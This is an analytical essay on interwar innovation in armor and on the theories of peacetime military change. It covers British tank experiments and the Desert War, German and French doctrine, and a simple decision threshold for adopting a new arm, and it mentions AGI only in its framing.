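# Interwar military innovation in armor, aircraft carriers and radar, and what it says about judging AGI

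## The interwar problem and the theories of how militaries change in peacetime

Between the armistice of November 1918 and December 1941, when Japan and the United States went to war, the armed forces of the major powers had to decide how far the tank, the aircraft carrier and radar would change the way they fought. They made these decisions in peacetime, years before any battle could test them, and their choices largely determined what they could fight with when war came. Historians and political scientists study this period as interwar military innovation. Defense institutions now face a similar judgment about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, which is one reason to study the interwar record.

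The First World War had left tanks and aircraft carriers half developed. The British army sent more than 400 tanks into the battle of Amiens on 8 August 1918, and four days later only six were fit for action. In July of that year, seven fighters took off from HMS Furious, a converted British warship, and destroyed two German airships in their sheds at Tondern, but none of the pilots landed back on the ship. Tank crews still carried pigeons to send messages, although aircraft could signal to artillery batteries by radio in Morse code. Murray (2002), in *Two Lectures*, lists carrier warfare, strategic bombing, submarine war and combined-arms tactics (tanks, infantry, artillery and aircraft fighting together) among the developments that existed in early form by November 1918. Radar came out of radio research in the following two decades, so nobody had a wartime precedent to argue from.

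The officers who judged these technologies had begun their careers with very different equipment. *Patterns of military innovation in the interwar period* (2012), the online edition of a chapter from a 1996 volume, opens with the US Army's 1907 test of twelve automobiles, which it found unsatisfactory as replacements for its standard transport. That same year Chester Nimitz, a new ensign, took command of a 92-foot gunboat in the Philippines, and thirty-seven years later he commanded a fleet with seventeen large carriers.

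Millett (1998) writes in *Military Innovation in the Interwar Period* that the research project behind the volume covered seven major powers: Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States. The volume covers them unevenly, since most chapters compare three countries and no chapter title names Italy or the Soviet Union. Much of what scholars believe about interwar innovation in general is therefore based on Britain, Germany and the United States.

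### Why peace teaches so little

In this literature, military innovation mostly means a major change in a service's organization, equipment and intended way of fighting. The term should not imply improvement, though it often does. Doctrine is the way of fighting that a service officially adopts and teaches. Calibration is a term from the study of forecasting. A service is well calibrated when its confidence in a technology, and in when it will matter, matches the evidence the service has. A general who thought in 1925 that tanks would decide the next war could have been right about their importance but badly wrong about when they would matter.

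Calibration normally comes from feedback. Weather forecasters get it every morning, but armed forces may wait twenty years for it. Michael Howard, a British historian whom Murray cites, compared the peacetime officer to a surgeon who has to stop operating for two or three decades, reads books and practices on rubber dummies, and then goes back to live patients.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Military Organizations, the Business of War, and what it means for Innovation* gives practical reasons why new weapons are hard to test in peacetime. Moving a full corps of two or three divisions is so expensive and disruptive that armies almost never do it for practice. Truly realistic training kills people. Trials can show whether a vehicle's engine lasts a hundred miles, but they reveal little about how a frightened and inventive enemy will respond to the vehicle. In interwar exercises, umpires decided which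 tanks the other side had knocked out, but they had to rely on assumptions about tanks and guns that were themselves in dispute. The services also did not know whom, where or when they would fight.

Most militaries also did not make full use of the feedback they already had. Murray argues that armies rarely study the last war, and that when they do, they tend to pick out what suits them. He therefore thinks the old complaint that armies prepare for the last war is largely wrong. He found only two major efforts to learn the lessons of 1914–18, one by the German army and one by the headquarters of the American expeditionary force.

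The MIT notes also suggest a reason other than reactionary attitudes for generals to keep an old doctrine. Doctrine holds a force together in the confused first days of fighting. Even if someone proved on the eve of war that the doctrine was somewhat wrong, a sensible commander might keep it, because troops may fight better with a mediocre doctrine they all know than with a good one they have never practiced.

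### Five accounts of how change happens

If militaries learn so little from experience in peacetime, something else must make them change. Barry Posen (2014), in *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, first published in 1984, argues that civilians do. Large organizations run on standard procedures and dislike uncertainty, so they keep doing what they know unless outsiders intervene, and politicians usually don't. When a neighbor starts to arm, however, politicians become alarmed and begin to examine their military's plans. They lack the expertise to write doctrine themselves, so, as Small Wars Journal (2025) summarizes the argument, they work through "mavericks", officers who already want change and can supply the ideas. If this is right, innovation should cluster in the years after a threat appears, in the services that civilians pushed, and services left alone should stagnate. Posen based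 the theory on Britain, France and Germany. His main example of successful intervention is British fighter defense, although historians dispute who created it, and his example of an army that politicians left alone is the French, with its "methodical battle", a tightly scripted advance behind artillery.

Stephen Rosen disagreed in *Winning the Next War* (1991). A minister's backing may not win a maverick the respect of other officers, who may wait for the minister to leave. In Rosen's account, peacetime change starts with senior officers whom the service already respects. They form what he calls a new theory of victory, an explanation of how the service will win the next war and which tasks it must master to do so. They then open a promotion path so that young officers who take up the new specialty can expect to command something. Without that path, ambitious lieutenants stay away and the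 idea does not outlast its sponsors.

Unlike Posen's theory, Rosen's predicts that change should take about as long as it takes lieutenants to become admirals, and that budgets, intelligence about the enemy and civilian pressure should explain little of it. Rosen's main interwar case is American carrier aviation. In *Contemporary American Military Innovation*, Haelig classifies the theory as "bottom-up", which is an odd label for a process that senior officers start. Haelig also describes peacetime innovation in Rosen's theory as coming from the top, with little direct input from civilian leaders.

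Both theories assume that outsiders can infer from a service's position that it wants autonomy, resources and predictability. Elizabeth Kier denied this in *Imagining War* (2017, first published in 1997). She argued that domestic politics sets limits on an army, such as the length of conscript service, and that the army's own culture then determines what its officers think they can do within those limits. In France, her central case, politicians cut conscript service to one year in 1928. Many of them were on the left and saw a professional army as a danger to the republic. French officers believed that one-year conscripts could not carry out fast offensive operations, so they prepared for a slow, defensive war. Officers with a different culture might have reached a different conclusion about the same conscripts. On this view, two armies with the same machines and the same enemy can adopt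 opposite doctrines, and nobody could predict either doctrine without knowing how the officers saw the world.

Douglas Porch argued in *Military "Culture" and the Fall of France in 1940* that the French and British armies lost the campaign of 1940 because they carried out their doctrine badly, not because of the doctrine itself. If so, Kier may still be right about where French doctrine came from, but the defeat is not evidence that the doctrine was bad.

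A fourth theory attributes innovation to rivalry between armies, navies and air forces. Each wants money and missions, and each knows that a rival may take over whatever it neglects, so competition pushes all of them to develop new weapons sooner. As Haelig explains it, services of roughly equal standing can compete freely, whereas a junior branch within one service can be held back by the senior branches. Innovation should therefore come fastest where two services both have a claim on the same task. The evidence is mostly from the Cold War, however. Griffin (2017), in *Military Innovation Studies*, traces this school to work on the US Army of the 1950s and on American weapons programs such as the Polaris submarine missile. The best interwar candidate is naval aviation in the United States, where the Navy set up its own Bureau of Aeronautics in 1921 partly to keep its aircraft away from campaigners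 for a single independent air force. Rivalry may well speed up what one service can build alone but hold back changes that two services must make together. The MIT notes predict that such joint changes will be difficult, and they list German air support for the German navy among those that should have had "extremely hard going".

Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* examines which countries can adopt an innovation once it exists. A country needs the money to buy it and an organization able to change its recruiting, training and operations. A *Book Review* in the *Yale Review of International Studies* explains how Horowitz separates the two requirements. Financial intensity, or how much the innovation costs, depends mainly on the technology and is lower where the technology also has civilian uses. Organizational capital is a military's capacity for change, visible in its doctrine,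 education and training. On this theory, expensive innovations should spread slowly and to few countries. *The diffusion of military power*, the dissertation behind the book, states directly that innovations requiring deep reorganization can handicap even the richest states. Carrier warfare, the interwar example, required both heavy spending and deep reorganization, and by 1941 only Britain, Japan and the United States had substantial carrier fleets.

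These accounts are less exclusive than their authors sometimes make them sound. A frightened minister, a respected admiral and a jealous air force can all be present in the same decade, and a historian who looks for any one of them will usually find it. Haelig reports that Bradd Hayes, a US Navy captain who compared cases for the Pentagon in 1994, found that no single theory dominated. A more basic limit is that all five theories were built to explain why services change or fail to, and one can do that well without showing whether the change was wise.

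### The missing cases

Adam Grissom surveyed the field in 2006 and sorted most of it into four schools: civil-military relations, rivalry between services, rivalry within a service, and culture. Grissom also noticed that scholars implicitly defined an innovation as a change that significantly raises military effectiveness. *The Promise and Surprising Peril of Military Innovation* (Kuo, 2021) quotes Grissom's remark that "only reforms that produce greater military effectiveness are studied as innovations".

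The habit of assuming that innovation is good is especially strange because leading scholars knew better. Posen wrote in 1984 that neither innovation nor stagnation should be valued in advance, and suggested "stability" as a less loaded word for stagnation. Rosen looked for harmful innovations in the American services, reported finding no clear-cut case, and left the category out. Kuo, who argues that some interwar innovation did harm, knew of only two published political science studies that theorized about the damage innovation can do.

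This skews the evidence about how services respond to new technology. A service can adopt or decline a technology, and either choice can turn out well or badly. The literature has many cases of services that adopted one and won, and of services that declined one and lost. It has few cases of services that adopted one and suffered for it, and even fewer of services that were right to decline, because a sound refusal leaves almost nothing to study.

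Suppose a scholar finds that eight out of ten successful innovators protected their unconventional officers. If eight out of ten failed innovators did the same, protecting these officers makes a service more likely to change but no more likely to be right. A scholar who studies only the successes can't tell whether this is the case. The reverse problem affects caution, because the literature mainly covers cautious generals who lost and so is little help in recognizing one who had weighed the evidence correctly.

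### Two errors and a threshold

A military service can change too late, keeping an older way of fighting after the available evidence has turned against it, and suffer for it in war. This report calls that error costly conservatism. A service can also change too early, giving up proven methods for a new arm that does not perform as expected, and end up weaker than before. Kendrick Kuo calls this harmful innovation. He describes innovation as a balance between the combat power a service creates and the combat power it destroys to make room, when nobody knows the right balance beforehand.

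A little arithmetic makes the trade-off exact. Let *p* be the probability that the new arm will dominate the next war. Let *E* be the cost of a premature shift, which the service pays if it reorganizes around the new arm and the arm disappoints. *E* includes the old skills it let go as well as the money. Let *L* be the cost of a late shift, which it pays if it holds to the old way and the new arm dominates. Count a correct choice as costing nothing. Then:

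- the expected cost of shifting now is (1 − *p*) × *E*;
- the expected cost of holding is *p* × *L*.

Shifting is the better choice when (1 − *p*) × *E* is less than *p* × *L*. Expanding the left side gives *E* − *pE* < *pL*, so *E* < *p*(*E* + *L*), and therefore

*p* > *E* / (*E* + *L*).

As an illustration, suppose a premature shift would mean a loss of 20 units and a late one a loss of 60. The threshold for shifting is then 20/80, or 25 percent. A staff that puts the new arm's chances at 40 percent should shift, even though it thinks the new arm will probably disappoint, because its expected loss is 0.6 × 20 = 12 if it shifts and 0.4 × 60 = 24 if it holds. If the two losses were swapped, the threshold would rise to 75 percent, and a staff with the same estimate should hold.

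Nobody can therefore infer a service's beliefs from its decisions. An admiral who keeps building battleships may have an accurate view of aircraft and a very high *E*. Two countries with identical information may also be right to choose differently, because *L* is enormous for a country within reach of an enemy's bombers and smaller for one with an ocean in front of it and time to catch up. Murray notes that US Army units were in major combat in North Africa two years and four months after their service began to rearm, whereas the German army had more than six years to prepare. A country that can safely start that late has time to wait for better evidence.

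The formula is crude in two ways that matter for the interwar cases. It treats the choice as all or nothing, when a service could raise one experimental brigade or convert one ship and learn something about *p* at little expense before committing fully. It also leaves out timing. Technology moved quickly enough that a thousand tanks bought in 1928 might be obsolete by 1938, so a shift could be premature even when the arm had a great future.

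### Judging decisions without the result

Readers already know how these choices turned out, and that knowledge distorts their understanding of the choices. Murray writes that historians usually start from an extraordinary event, such as the German breakthrough on the Meuse in May 1940, and work backward to the decisions that led to it. This method leaves out the uncertainties, the accidents and the alternatives that nobody chose.

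Judging these decisions by their results can be unfair. Suppose, using the illustrative numbers, that ten services each face a different new weapon. Each has good grounds for giving its weapon a 40 percent chance of success, and each should shift if the chance is above 25 percent. All ten should therefore shift. On average, six of the weapons will disappoint, and a historian who knows only the results will call those six services reckless and the other four visionary, though all ten reasoned in the same way. The real record is even harder to interpret, because each service fought only one war, and the outcome depended on much besides the decision in question. Porch, for example, objects to Kier that an army with an adequate doctrine can still lose.

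The fairer test is whether a service's confidence matched the evidence it had when it decided, and whether its choice made sense given the harm each possible error would have done. But almost any blunder looks reasonable if we count only what the decision-makers knew, and sometimes they deliberately avoided finding out more. The evidence therefore has to include what the service could easily have learned, from a trial it declined to run or a foreign report it left unread.

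For the same reason, the most useful sources are those written before the battle, such as exercise reports, budget papers, committee minutes and attachés' dispatches. Memoirs need more care. Basil Liddell Hart and Heinz Guderian, two of the best-known advocates of armored warfare, published theirs after 1945, when both knew which side of the argument had won.

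## British tanks: bold experiments and poor results in the desert

Liddell Hart, a retired army captain turned journalist, had campaigned for armored forces since the 1920s. In 1959 he published *The Tanks*, a history of the Royal Tank Regiment, and his version of British armor between the wars was the standard one for about 25 years. In his account, a few officers saw after 1918 that fast tanks would decide the next war, but conservative generals held them back, and British armor did badly in the Second World War as a result.

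From the 1980s, historians including Robert Larson, Harold Winton, J. P. Harris and David French rejected this account. They found that most generals wanted to mechanize but disagreed about the pace. French (2001), in *Doctrine and Organization in the British Army, 1919–1932*, showed that the general staff kept developing its doctrine throughout the 1920s, whereas earlier historians had assumed that it ignored the lessons of the First World War until a committee collected them in 1932. Kuo goes further and argues that the generals listened to the tank enthusiasts too much. British armor is his main example of harmful innovation. Liddell Hart and Kuo agree that British tanks did badly in the desert but give opposite reasons.

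### An army with too much to do

In August 1919 the cabinet told the armed forces to budget on the assumption that the British Empire would fight no great war for ten years and would need no expeditionary force. Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, objected that Britain could not safely be nine and a half years away from readiness. In 1928 Winston Churchill, then in charge of the Treasury, persuaded the cabinet that the ten years in this Ten Year Rule should restart each day. The cabinet dropped the rule in March 1932 but warned the services that this did not mean they could spend freely.

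Defense spending fell from £766 million in 1919–20 to £189 million two years later and £102 million in 1932. The army shrank from 3.5 million men at the armistice to 800,000 within a year, and to 350,000 the year after. Between the 1922–23 and 1925–26 budgets, almost all the real cuts in defense came from the army, which lost a quarter of its funding.

The army's duties had grown in the meantime. The empire now covered about a quarter of the world's land, up from a fifth before the war, and India and the Dominions would no longer send troops to emergencies elsewhere. The army also faced a rebellion in Ireland, large strikes at home and, from 1925, a treaty obligation to help guarantee the borders between Germany, France and Belgium. Sir Henry Wilson, its professional head, told his minister in 1920 that the army was "strong nowhere, weak everywhere". A reviewer in History in Focus thinks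 French gives these imperial duties too little weight, and notes that a handbook for officers on India's North West Frontier, published in 1932, went through four editions in seven years.

### The tank as a saving

Liddell Hart and Colonel J. F. C. Fuller, wartime chief of staff of the Tank Corps, were the best-known advocates of a new kind of army. Three officers of the Royal Tank Corps, George Lindsay, Charles Broad and Percy Hobart, did most of the practical work. They all wanted a force made up almost entirely of tanks. Liddell Hart wrote in 1924 that the tank would "swallow the infantryman, the field artilleryman, the engineer and signaller". The force would first defeat the enemy's tanks, then drive around the flank to wreck headquarters and supply lines, while infantry and artillery followed to occupy the ground.

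The alternative was the method that had worked in 1918, in which artillery silenced the enemy's guns and infantry advanced behind a moving curtain of shells with help from tanks. This required a great many men and shells, and hard practice. Fuller claimed that one division of his new army would be worth four or more ordinary ones in a great war, and almost any number in a colonial one. Fast tanks could cross long distances to reach a revolt, and tanks spraying non-lethal gas could disperse a riot. The tank would thus serve all the army's commitments with fewer soldiers.

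The reformers assumed a flat budget, which made their scheme dangerous because any new spending required an equal cut elsewhere. A richer army could have bought tanks and kept its artillery and infantry in good order until it knew more. The British army had to fund tanks by cutting its older arms, which made a premature shift both more harmful (a higher *E* in the earlier formula) and more tempting.

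### The exercises of 1927 and 1928

The army began with a cheap experiment. Sir George Milne, who became its professional head in 1926, agreed to raise an Experimental Mechanized Force, the first armored formation in the world. Fuller turned down the command because it came with garrison duties and no extra staff, so an infantryman, Robert Collins, took it. The force assembled on Salisbury Plain in May 1927. It was much more mixed than the tank enthusiasts wanted, with armored cars, sixteen tankettes, a machine-gun battalion, artillery and engineers as well as a battalion of Vickers medium tanks.

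That summer Collins's force faced an infantry division and a brigade of horsed cavalry under Sir John Burnett-Stuart. The two sides started 35 miles apart and competed for high ground near Andover. Collins's fastest vehicles slipped past the cavalry, covered 40 miles and seized the bridges that the rest of the force needed. His armored cars then pinned the head of the enemy column while tanks and aircraft attacked it. But at night his force camped while the infantry kept marching. His scouts saw the infantry leave but had no radio, and the motorcycle carrying their message broke down. Part of the infantry division reached the high ground the next day and won, although Collins's force had surrounded it and was counterattacking.

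The exercise was better evidence about radios than about whether tanks could fight alone, and almost everyone found support in it for what they already thought. Collins stressed how vulnerable his vehicles were to artillery and anti-tank guns. The general staff complained that the force had attacked without arranging enough supporting fire. Liddell Hart concluded that a mechanized force could strike wherever it liked without fearing the enemy, and Milne told the troops that they were "on absolutely the right lines". Even Burnett-Stuart, whose infantry had just won, said the army should now treat the tank as its main weapon.

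In 1928 the renamed Armoured Force had 280 vehicles of fifteen designs. It and a cavalry brigade faced the same infantry division, which now had a tank company, armored cars, a cavalry regiment and more artillery. The infantry division fought them to a stalemate. Burnett-Stuart, who directed the maneuvers, admitted that he had planned them to expose the force's limits.

Liddell Hart blamed the stalemate on the vehicles that were not tanks. He had a point, since a mixed force could move together only slowly. But the army could solve that problem either by giving infantry and gunners vehicles that kept up with the tanks or by leaving them behind, which was cheaper. Liddell Hart chose to leave them behind, allowing at most one company of infantry for stealthy work. Milne proposed a future brigade much like this.

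The army broke up the force early in 1929. In 1931 Broad assembled an experimental tank brigade that had no infantry or artillery. It was most admired for holding formation through a bank of fog, with the help of flags and a few radios. The army made the brigade permanent in 1933 and put Hobart in command.

### The exercises of 1934

Liddell Hart's newspaper report *Tanks Come Home* (1934) describes an exercise in which the medium tanks of Hobart's brigade averaged 100 miles in twenty-four hours and the light tanks 130, much of it in the dark, while aircraft searched for them without success. In the exercise's scenario, the brigade had already spread havoc behind enemy lines and was on its way home, so the exercise tested driving, navigation and concealment but not fighting.

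The September exercise was harder. Lindsay now favored a division of all arms, and he and Hobart agreed to combine the Tank Brigade with a motorized infantry brigade and motorized artillery in a temporary Mobile Force under Lindsay's command. Lindsay had three days to get behind an infantry division supported by horsed cavalry and armored cars, and raid targets near Amesbury. A defended canal lay in the way, and the exercise started at two in the morning, with only four hours of darkness left.

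Lindsay had no staff of his own, and the staffs of his two brigades quarreled. Hobart rejected an early plan because it would have split his tanks among mixed columns. Under the final plan, the infantry drove 50 miles by night, took the canal crossings easily and then waited under simulated bombing for the tanks. By the time the tanks arrived, the enemy was ready. The umpires ruled that air attack had forced the Mobile Force to retreat. The defenders blocked its roads home with mines and guns, but much of the force found a way around.

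The Royal Tank Corps blamed Lindsay, and Liddell Hart blamed the umpires. Hobart, who at one point had nearly refused to go on, later defended the umpires' bias as necessary to restore the morale of soldiers who had spent the summer losing to tanks. The bias may have helped morale, but it spoiled the army's best chance to learn whether a mixed force worked better than tanks alone.

Kuo calls the 1934 trials the last attempt to moderate radical ideas about armor and says that Hobart's independent brigade then eclipsed Lindsay's division. Harris, in *Men, Ideas and Tanks* (1995), found that the general staff's attitude did not change, and that the head of the army decided the next month to form a mobile division, largely because of Lindsay's views. Both are partly right, because the army did create the division but kept reducing its infantry and guns. The last prewar version had one infantry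 battalion, compared with the four that later became standard.

### Guns and broken tracks

The main objections to an all-tank force were that guns would stop the tanks and that the tanks would break down. Both came from experience. In the First World War the Germans had destroyed British tanks with field guns, mines, anti-tank rifles and armor-piercing bullets, and between the wars even a small high-velocity gun could knock out any British tank with a direct hit. The writer Victor Germains published both objections in 1927 and 1928, and the *Army Quarterly* dismissed him as too theoretical. Broad also warned in his official manual of 1929 that a frontal attack on prepared defenses would bring very heavy losses without covering fire. But he gave five pages to armored brigades attacking independently and half a page to attacks with infantry and cavalry.

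Liddell Hart doubted that anti-tank guns would stop tanks. In exercises a flag stood for an anti-tank gun, and he complained that real guns were too expensive, unlike flags, for any infantry division to afford enough of them to protect itself all round. He expected smaller armies in the next war, with open flanks that fast tanks could drive around. Once radio let a commander control tanks on the move, he thought they could overrun a few scattered guns. These were reasonable guesses in peacetime, but they depended on what an enemy would choose to buy. Umpires could also err in favor of the tanks, as in one set of maneuvers in the 1930s when they ruled that 200 tanks with 650 men had overwhelmed 2,400 defenders who had mines, howitzers and anti-tank guns.

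The evidence on breakdowns was less ambiguous. The force of 1927 had lost many of its medium tanks on short trips. When Italy attacked Abyssinia in 1935, Britain responded by sending an armored Mobile Force to Egypt with the newest light tanks, and so many tracks broke that soldiers called it the "Mobile Farce". Four years before the war, the army already had fairly clear evidence that its tanks could not rely on movement alone to survive.

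### Kuo's theory of harmful innovation

Kuo set out to explain why an army would act against such evidence. He developed the argument in a dissertation, *Military Magic*, and published a version in *International Security* in 2022. He starts from the gap between what a government asks of a service and the money and people it provides. If commitments grow or resources shrink, but not both, Kuo calls the gap an "undermatch". A service in that position can test a new weapon slowly while it keeps its old skills. If both happen, he calls the gap a "wicked mismatch".

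In a wicked mismatch, officers doubt that they can carry out their missions. They consider a radical proposal they would normally turn down, because it promises to do far more with far less. They need it to work, so they interpret doubtful trial results generously and adopt it before anyone has answered the critics. They also cut the older arms to pay for it. When war comes, the new arm can't do the job alone, and the service has lost the skills that would have made up for its weaknesses. After enough defeats, the service returns to the older methods, which Kuo treats as the last sign that the innovation did harm.

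Most of this fits Britain well, especially the generous reading of trials, but the claim that the army rushed does not. Ten years passed between the first experimental force and the Mobile Division of 1937. As late as September 1935, United Press Association's *Mechanised Units* reported that the tank brigade was Britain's only permanent mechanized formation. The army had plenty of time to test tanks properly against guns but did not do so.

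### The Desert War, February 1941 to November 1942

Kuo compares the British with the Germans, whose armored divisions trained in combined-arms tactics. His comparison runs from February 1941, when German forces reached Libya, to November 1942, when American landings in North Africa complicated it. The British should have had the advantage, since they usually started a battle with more infantry, tanks and artillery, and Hobart had trained their armored troops in the desert, which had the open country his theory required.

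The British did not have the advantage at first. When Erwin Rommel, the German commander, attacked in March 1941, the British 2nd Armoured Division had 102 tanks in Libya, against an official strength of 342. He drove the British out of Libya except for the port of Tobruk, which he besieged. In June, in Operation Battleaxe, the British sent about 190 tanks to relieve Tobruk and lost 91 of them in three days, while the Germans permanently lost about a dozen. For Operation Crusader in November, the British gathered more than 700 tanks against fewer than 400 German and Italian ones. They reached Tobruk but again lost very many tanks, and Rommel soon pushed them back. At Gazala in May 1942, they began with about 850 tanks against 560. On 12 and 13 June, their strength fell from about 300 tanks to about 70, and Rommel took Tobruk the following week.

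British commanders wanted a decisive battle of tank against tank, but the Germans preferred to destroy tanks with anti-tank guns. They pushed these guns forward with their own tanks, or had the tanks fall back to draw the British onto a hidden line of guns. Infantry and artillery could have found and shelled the guns, but a British armored division usually left both in the rear, and neither knew how to work with fast tanks. In Crusader the British had far more field artillery in total, yet the Germans usually had more of it where the tanks were fighting. The infantry suffered too. Its commanders expected British tanks to protect their men from German ones, and some would not advance without them, so the army scattered its armor to keep the infantry safe.

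People on both sides gave this explanation at the time. Rommel remarked that British armored divisions, unlike his own, consisted entirely of armor. William Gott, who commanded one of them, said that the Germans coordinated guns, infantry and tanks in every phase of a battle. After Gazala, the British commander-in-chief, Sir Claude Auchinleck, complained that armor and the other arms cooperated poorly.

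Results improved from July 1942, when the British stopped Rommel near El Alamein in Egypt. Their artillery began to concentrate its fire, infantry got more anti-tank guns of their own, and tanks waited behind ridges for the enemy to come to them. At Alam Halfa, at the end of August, they held fire until German tanks were within 300 yards, and more than 100 field guns joined in. Bernard Montgomery, who had taken over in August, then spent almost two months rehearsing an attack that resembled those of 1918. In October his guns destroyed up to half of the enemy's anti-tank guns before the infantry advanced behind a creeping barrage. He had predicted a battle of ten to twelve days with about 13,000 casualties, and it lasted twelve days with 13,110 casualties.

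### Other explanations for the defeats

Late rearmament is the most obvious alternative explanation. Even after 1932 the government gave most of the new money to the navy and air force, and Aspects of History's *The Decline of the British Army Between the Wars* argues that Britain was unready for a first-class European enemy in 1939 because it had never prepared to fight one. Late rearmament explains the poor results in the spring of 1941, when the British had too few tanks, but not those at Crusader or Gazala, where they had many more than the enemy. Kuo adds that Britain was building more tanks per month than Germany by August 1939, and that the Germans, whom the Versailles Treaty had forbidden to own tanks, had less experience with them.

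Command is harder to rule out as an explanation. Kuo points out that Rommel led the Axis forces during most of the British defeats and most of the recovery, so his skill cannot explain the change. But the British did change commanders, and much else improved in the same months. By October they had new American tanks and roughly twice the enemy's strength. The front at El Alamein also ran from the sea to the Qattara Depression, which tanks could not cross, so neither side had an open flank. Kuo's best reply is that the British defense improved in July, before Montgomery arrived. However, British counterattacks that month still failed.

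The army had also split its tanks into slow, thickly armored infantry tanks, which supported men on foot, and fast, thinly armored cruisers, which fought in the armored divisions. This split came partly from the thinking that Kuo criticizes, and it gave cruiser crews little reason to learn to work with infantry. Most tanks of both kinds carried a small gun with no explosive shell, so they had difficulty killing the crew of a dug-in anti-tank gun. The plans for the Tank Brigade in 1934 had called for some tanks that could fire explosive shells, but none existed, so ordinary medium tanks stood in for them.

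German anti-tank guns were better than British ones, as Kuo concedes, and they caused many of the British tank losses. The guns alone do not explain why British tanks kept charging them without artillery support. Regiments of the old Royal Tank Corps fought in much the same way as the former cavalry regiments, whose habits some historians blame for these charges.

Searle's *The Great Doctrine Disaster* (2023) is the most serious challenge to Kuo's account. Searle argues that British armor doctrine was coherent and innovative until 1935, but that the army then suppressed a new tank training manual, mechanized the cavalry when it should have expanded the Royal Tank Corps, and stopped coordinating its manuals. If he is right, the harm came from what the army did after the experiments, and the enthusiasts of the 1920s deserve less blame. The shrinking share of infantry in the armored division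 after 1935 is consistent with both accounts.

Comparing the British and German armies cannot settle whether Kuo's theory is right, because the two countries differed in far more than the gap between their tasks and their means. Kuo himself says that only Britain tests the theory directly, since he makes no prediction about how innovation turns out in an undermatch. *Military Magic* adds two American comparisons from after 1945, one on strategic air warfare and one on army divisions designed in the 1950s and 1960s. The most useful further cases would be overstretched services that did not gamble, and the Royal Navy was one in the same period. In April 1931 its head reported that spending cuts had left the fleet unable to protect the empire's trade in a war, yet the navy kept the battleship at the center of its plans.

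## German, French, Soviet and American tanks: four answers to one machine

Four other armies could learn from the same battles of 1917 and 1918 as the British. By the summer of 1940, Germany had ten armored divisions that combined tanks with other arms. France had kept most of its tanks outside its armored divisions and used many of them to support the infantry. The Soviet Union had built the largest tank force in the world and then broken up its biggest tank formations, and the United States was only starting to set up an armored branch. Germany seems to have judged best, because its tanks led an attack that defeated France in six weeks, though many German generals expected less of their tanks than later accounts suggest, and the French had good reasons for much of what they did.

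### Germany: a doctrine before the tanks

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 long-service volunteers and banned it from owning tanks or military aircraft. The ban on tanks made little difference at first. According to Corum's *A Clash of Military Cultures* (1994), France built 4,300 tanks during the First World War, while Germany fielded a few dozen, only 20 of them German-made.

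Hans von Seeckt ran the German general staff after the war and commanded the army from 1920 to 1926. He set up 57 committees to study the war and, as Murray recounts, asked them which situations nobody had foreseen, how well prewar ideas had coped with those situations, what guidelines had come out of the use of new weapons, and which new problems still had no solution. About 500 officers worked on these questions, and in 1921 the army turned their answers into a manual, *Leadership and Battle with Combined Arms*.

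The manual treated movement as more important than firepower and required junior officers to use their initiative. Under it, a few guns moved up quickly were better than many moved up slowly. It gave aircraft an important role, and tanks had a large place in German doctrine throughout the 1920s, although the army could legally own neither. Seeckt had to plan to defend Germany against the stronger French army and France's eastern allies, and he hoped mobility would make up for smaller numbers. Scarcity had led the British enthusiasts to want tanks to replace the other arms, whereas Seeckt wanted all the arms to move faster.

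The army got around the treaty with Soviet help. From 1929 to 1933 it ran a secret tank school, Kama, near Kazan on the Volga, where German and Soviet officers trained together and German firms tested prototypes. At home, troops practiced with cars made to look like tanks. The army's weapons office assigned signals officers to the tank projects so that each tank would have a radio, and put artillery officers in charge of the guns.

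Hitler openly rejected the treaty's military limits in 1935, and that October the army formed its first three panzer (armored) divisions. Each had four tank battalions along with motorized infantry, motorcycle troops, artillery, anti-tank guns, engineers and signals units, all able to keep up with the tanks. Most of the tanks were tiny Panzer Is armed only with machine guns. The organization was years ahead of the equipment, but crews and staffs could practice working together while they waited for better tanks.

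### The plan and the legend of "blitzkrieg"

In *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, first published in 1995, the German military historian Karl-Heinz Frieser argued that Germany's victory in 1940 was not inevitable and that many German generals feared disaster on the eve of the attack. He rejected the explanation many writers had given after 1940, which credited the victory to a new theory, "blitzkrieg" or lightning war, in which massed tanks and dive-bombers would win whole campaigns in weeks.

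The documents on doctrine support Frieser. The manual that replaced Seeckt's in 1933–34 did not envisage independent armored divisions, and Guderian's 1937 book in favor of them met considerable skepticism inside the army. Since 1921 the Germans had planned a way of fighting battles, with quick decisions by junior commanders and close cooperation between arms. As Kuo puts it, they mechanized the tactics of 1918. They had no settled theory of how such battles would lead to the defeat of a great power.

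The campaign plan came late and met resistance. The first version put the main attack through central Belgium, where the best French troops would have met it. Erich von Manstein, a staff officer, proposed sending most of the armor through the wooded Ardennes hills to cross the river Meuse around Sedan. Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940 Accident or Design* recounts that Franz Halder, the chief of the general staff, opposed the idea at first, that it was adopted because Hitler intervened, and that Guderian then broke out from Sedan against Halder's instructions. Guderian's disobedience was part of the reason the campaign moved so fast.

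Most of the army could not have moved at that speed anyway. Porch's *France in the Age of Total War* (2022) cites Frieser's description of a "semi-modern" force in which 10 panzer and 6 motorized divisions led 141 old-fashioned ones that relied mostly on horses. Geoffrey Wawro's *Nature of the German Army* estimates that horses pulled 85 percent of the army in 1939 and still did in 1944. Germany had committed to tanks, but it had mechanized or motorized only about a tenth of its divisions and left the rest much as they were. Shortages of fuel and vehicles probably had as much to do with this as prudence.

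### France and the methodical battle

The French army set out its lessons from the war in 1921, in instructions that one of its manuals called provisional but that stayed in force until 1936. The army held that firepower now dominated the battlefield and that attacking meant carrying fire forward. In the resulting "methodical battle", army and corps headquarters planned everything in advance. Massed artillery bombarded the enemy, then infantry and tanks advanced about five kilometers to a line marked on the map. They stopped there even if the way ahead was open, so that the artillery could move up and begin another bombardment, often on another day. In defense, the army would hold a continuous front and seal off any breach before counterattacking.

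The French had won this way in 1918, after the failed offensives and mutinies of the year before. The war had killed about 1.3 million French soldiers, and Germany had far more young men, so a doctrine that used heavy shelling to save soldiers' lives had an obvious appeal.

It also suited soldiers with little training. Parliament cut the term of military service to two years in 1921, 18 months in 1923 and one year in 1928. Doughty (1974), in *De Gaulle's Concept of a Mobile, Professional Army*, explains that French law described the peacetime army as an organization for training, not fighting. The real army would be the "nation in arms", the reservists who would mobilize behind the frontier defenses. Republicans also trusted such an army not to attack a neighbor. Headquarters had less confidence in it, and in 1925 five of eight senior corps commanders did not think reserve sergeants could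 lead even a small combat group.

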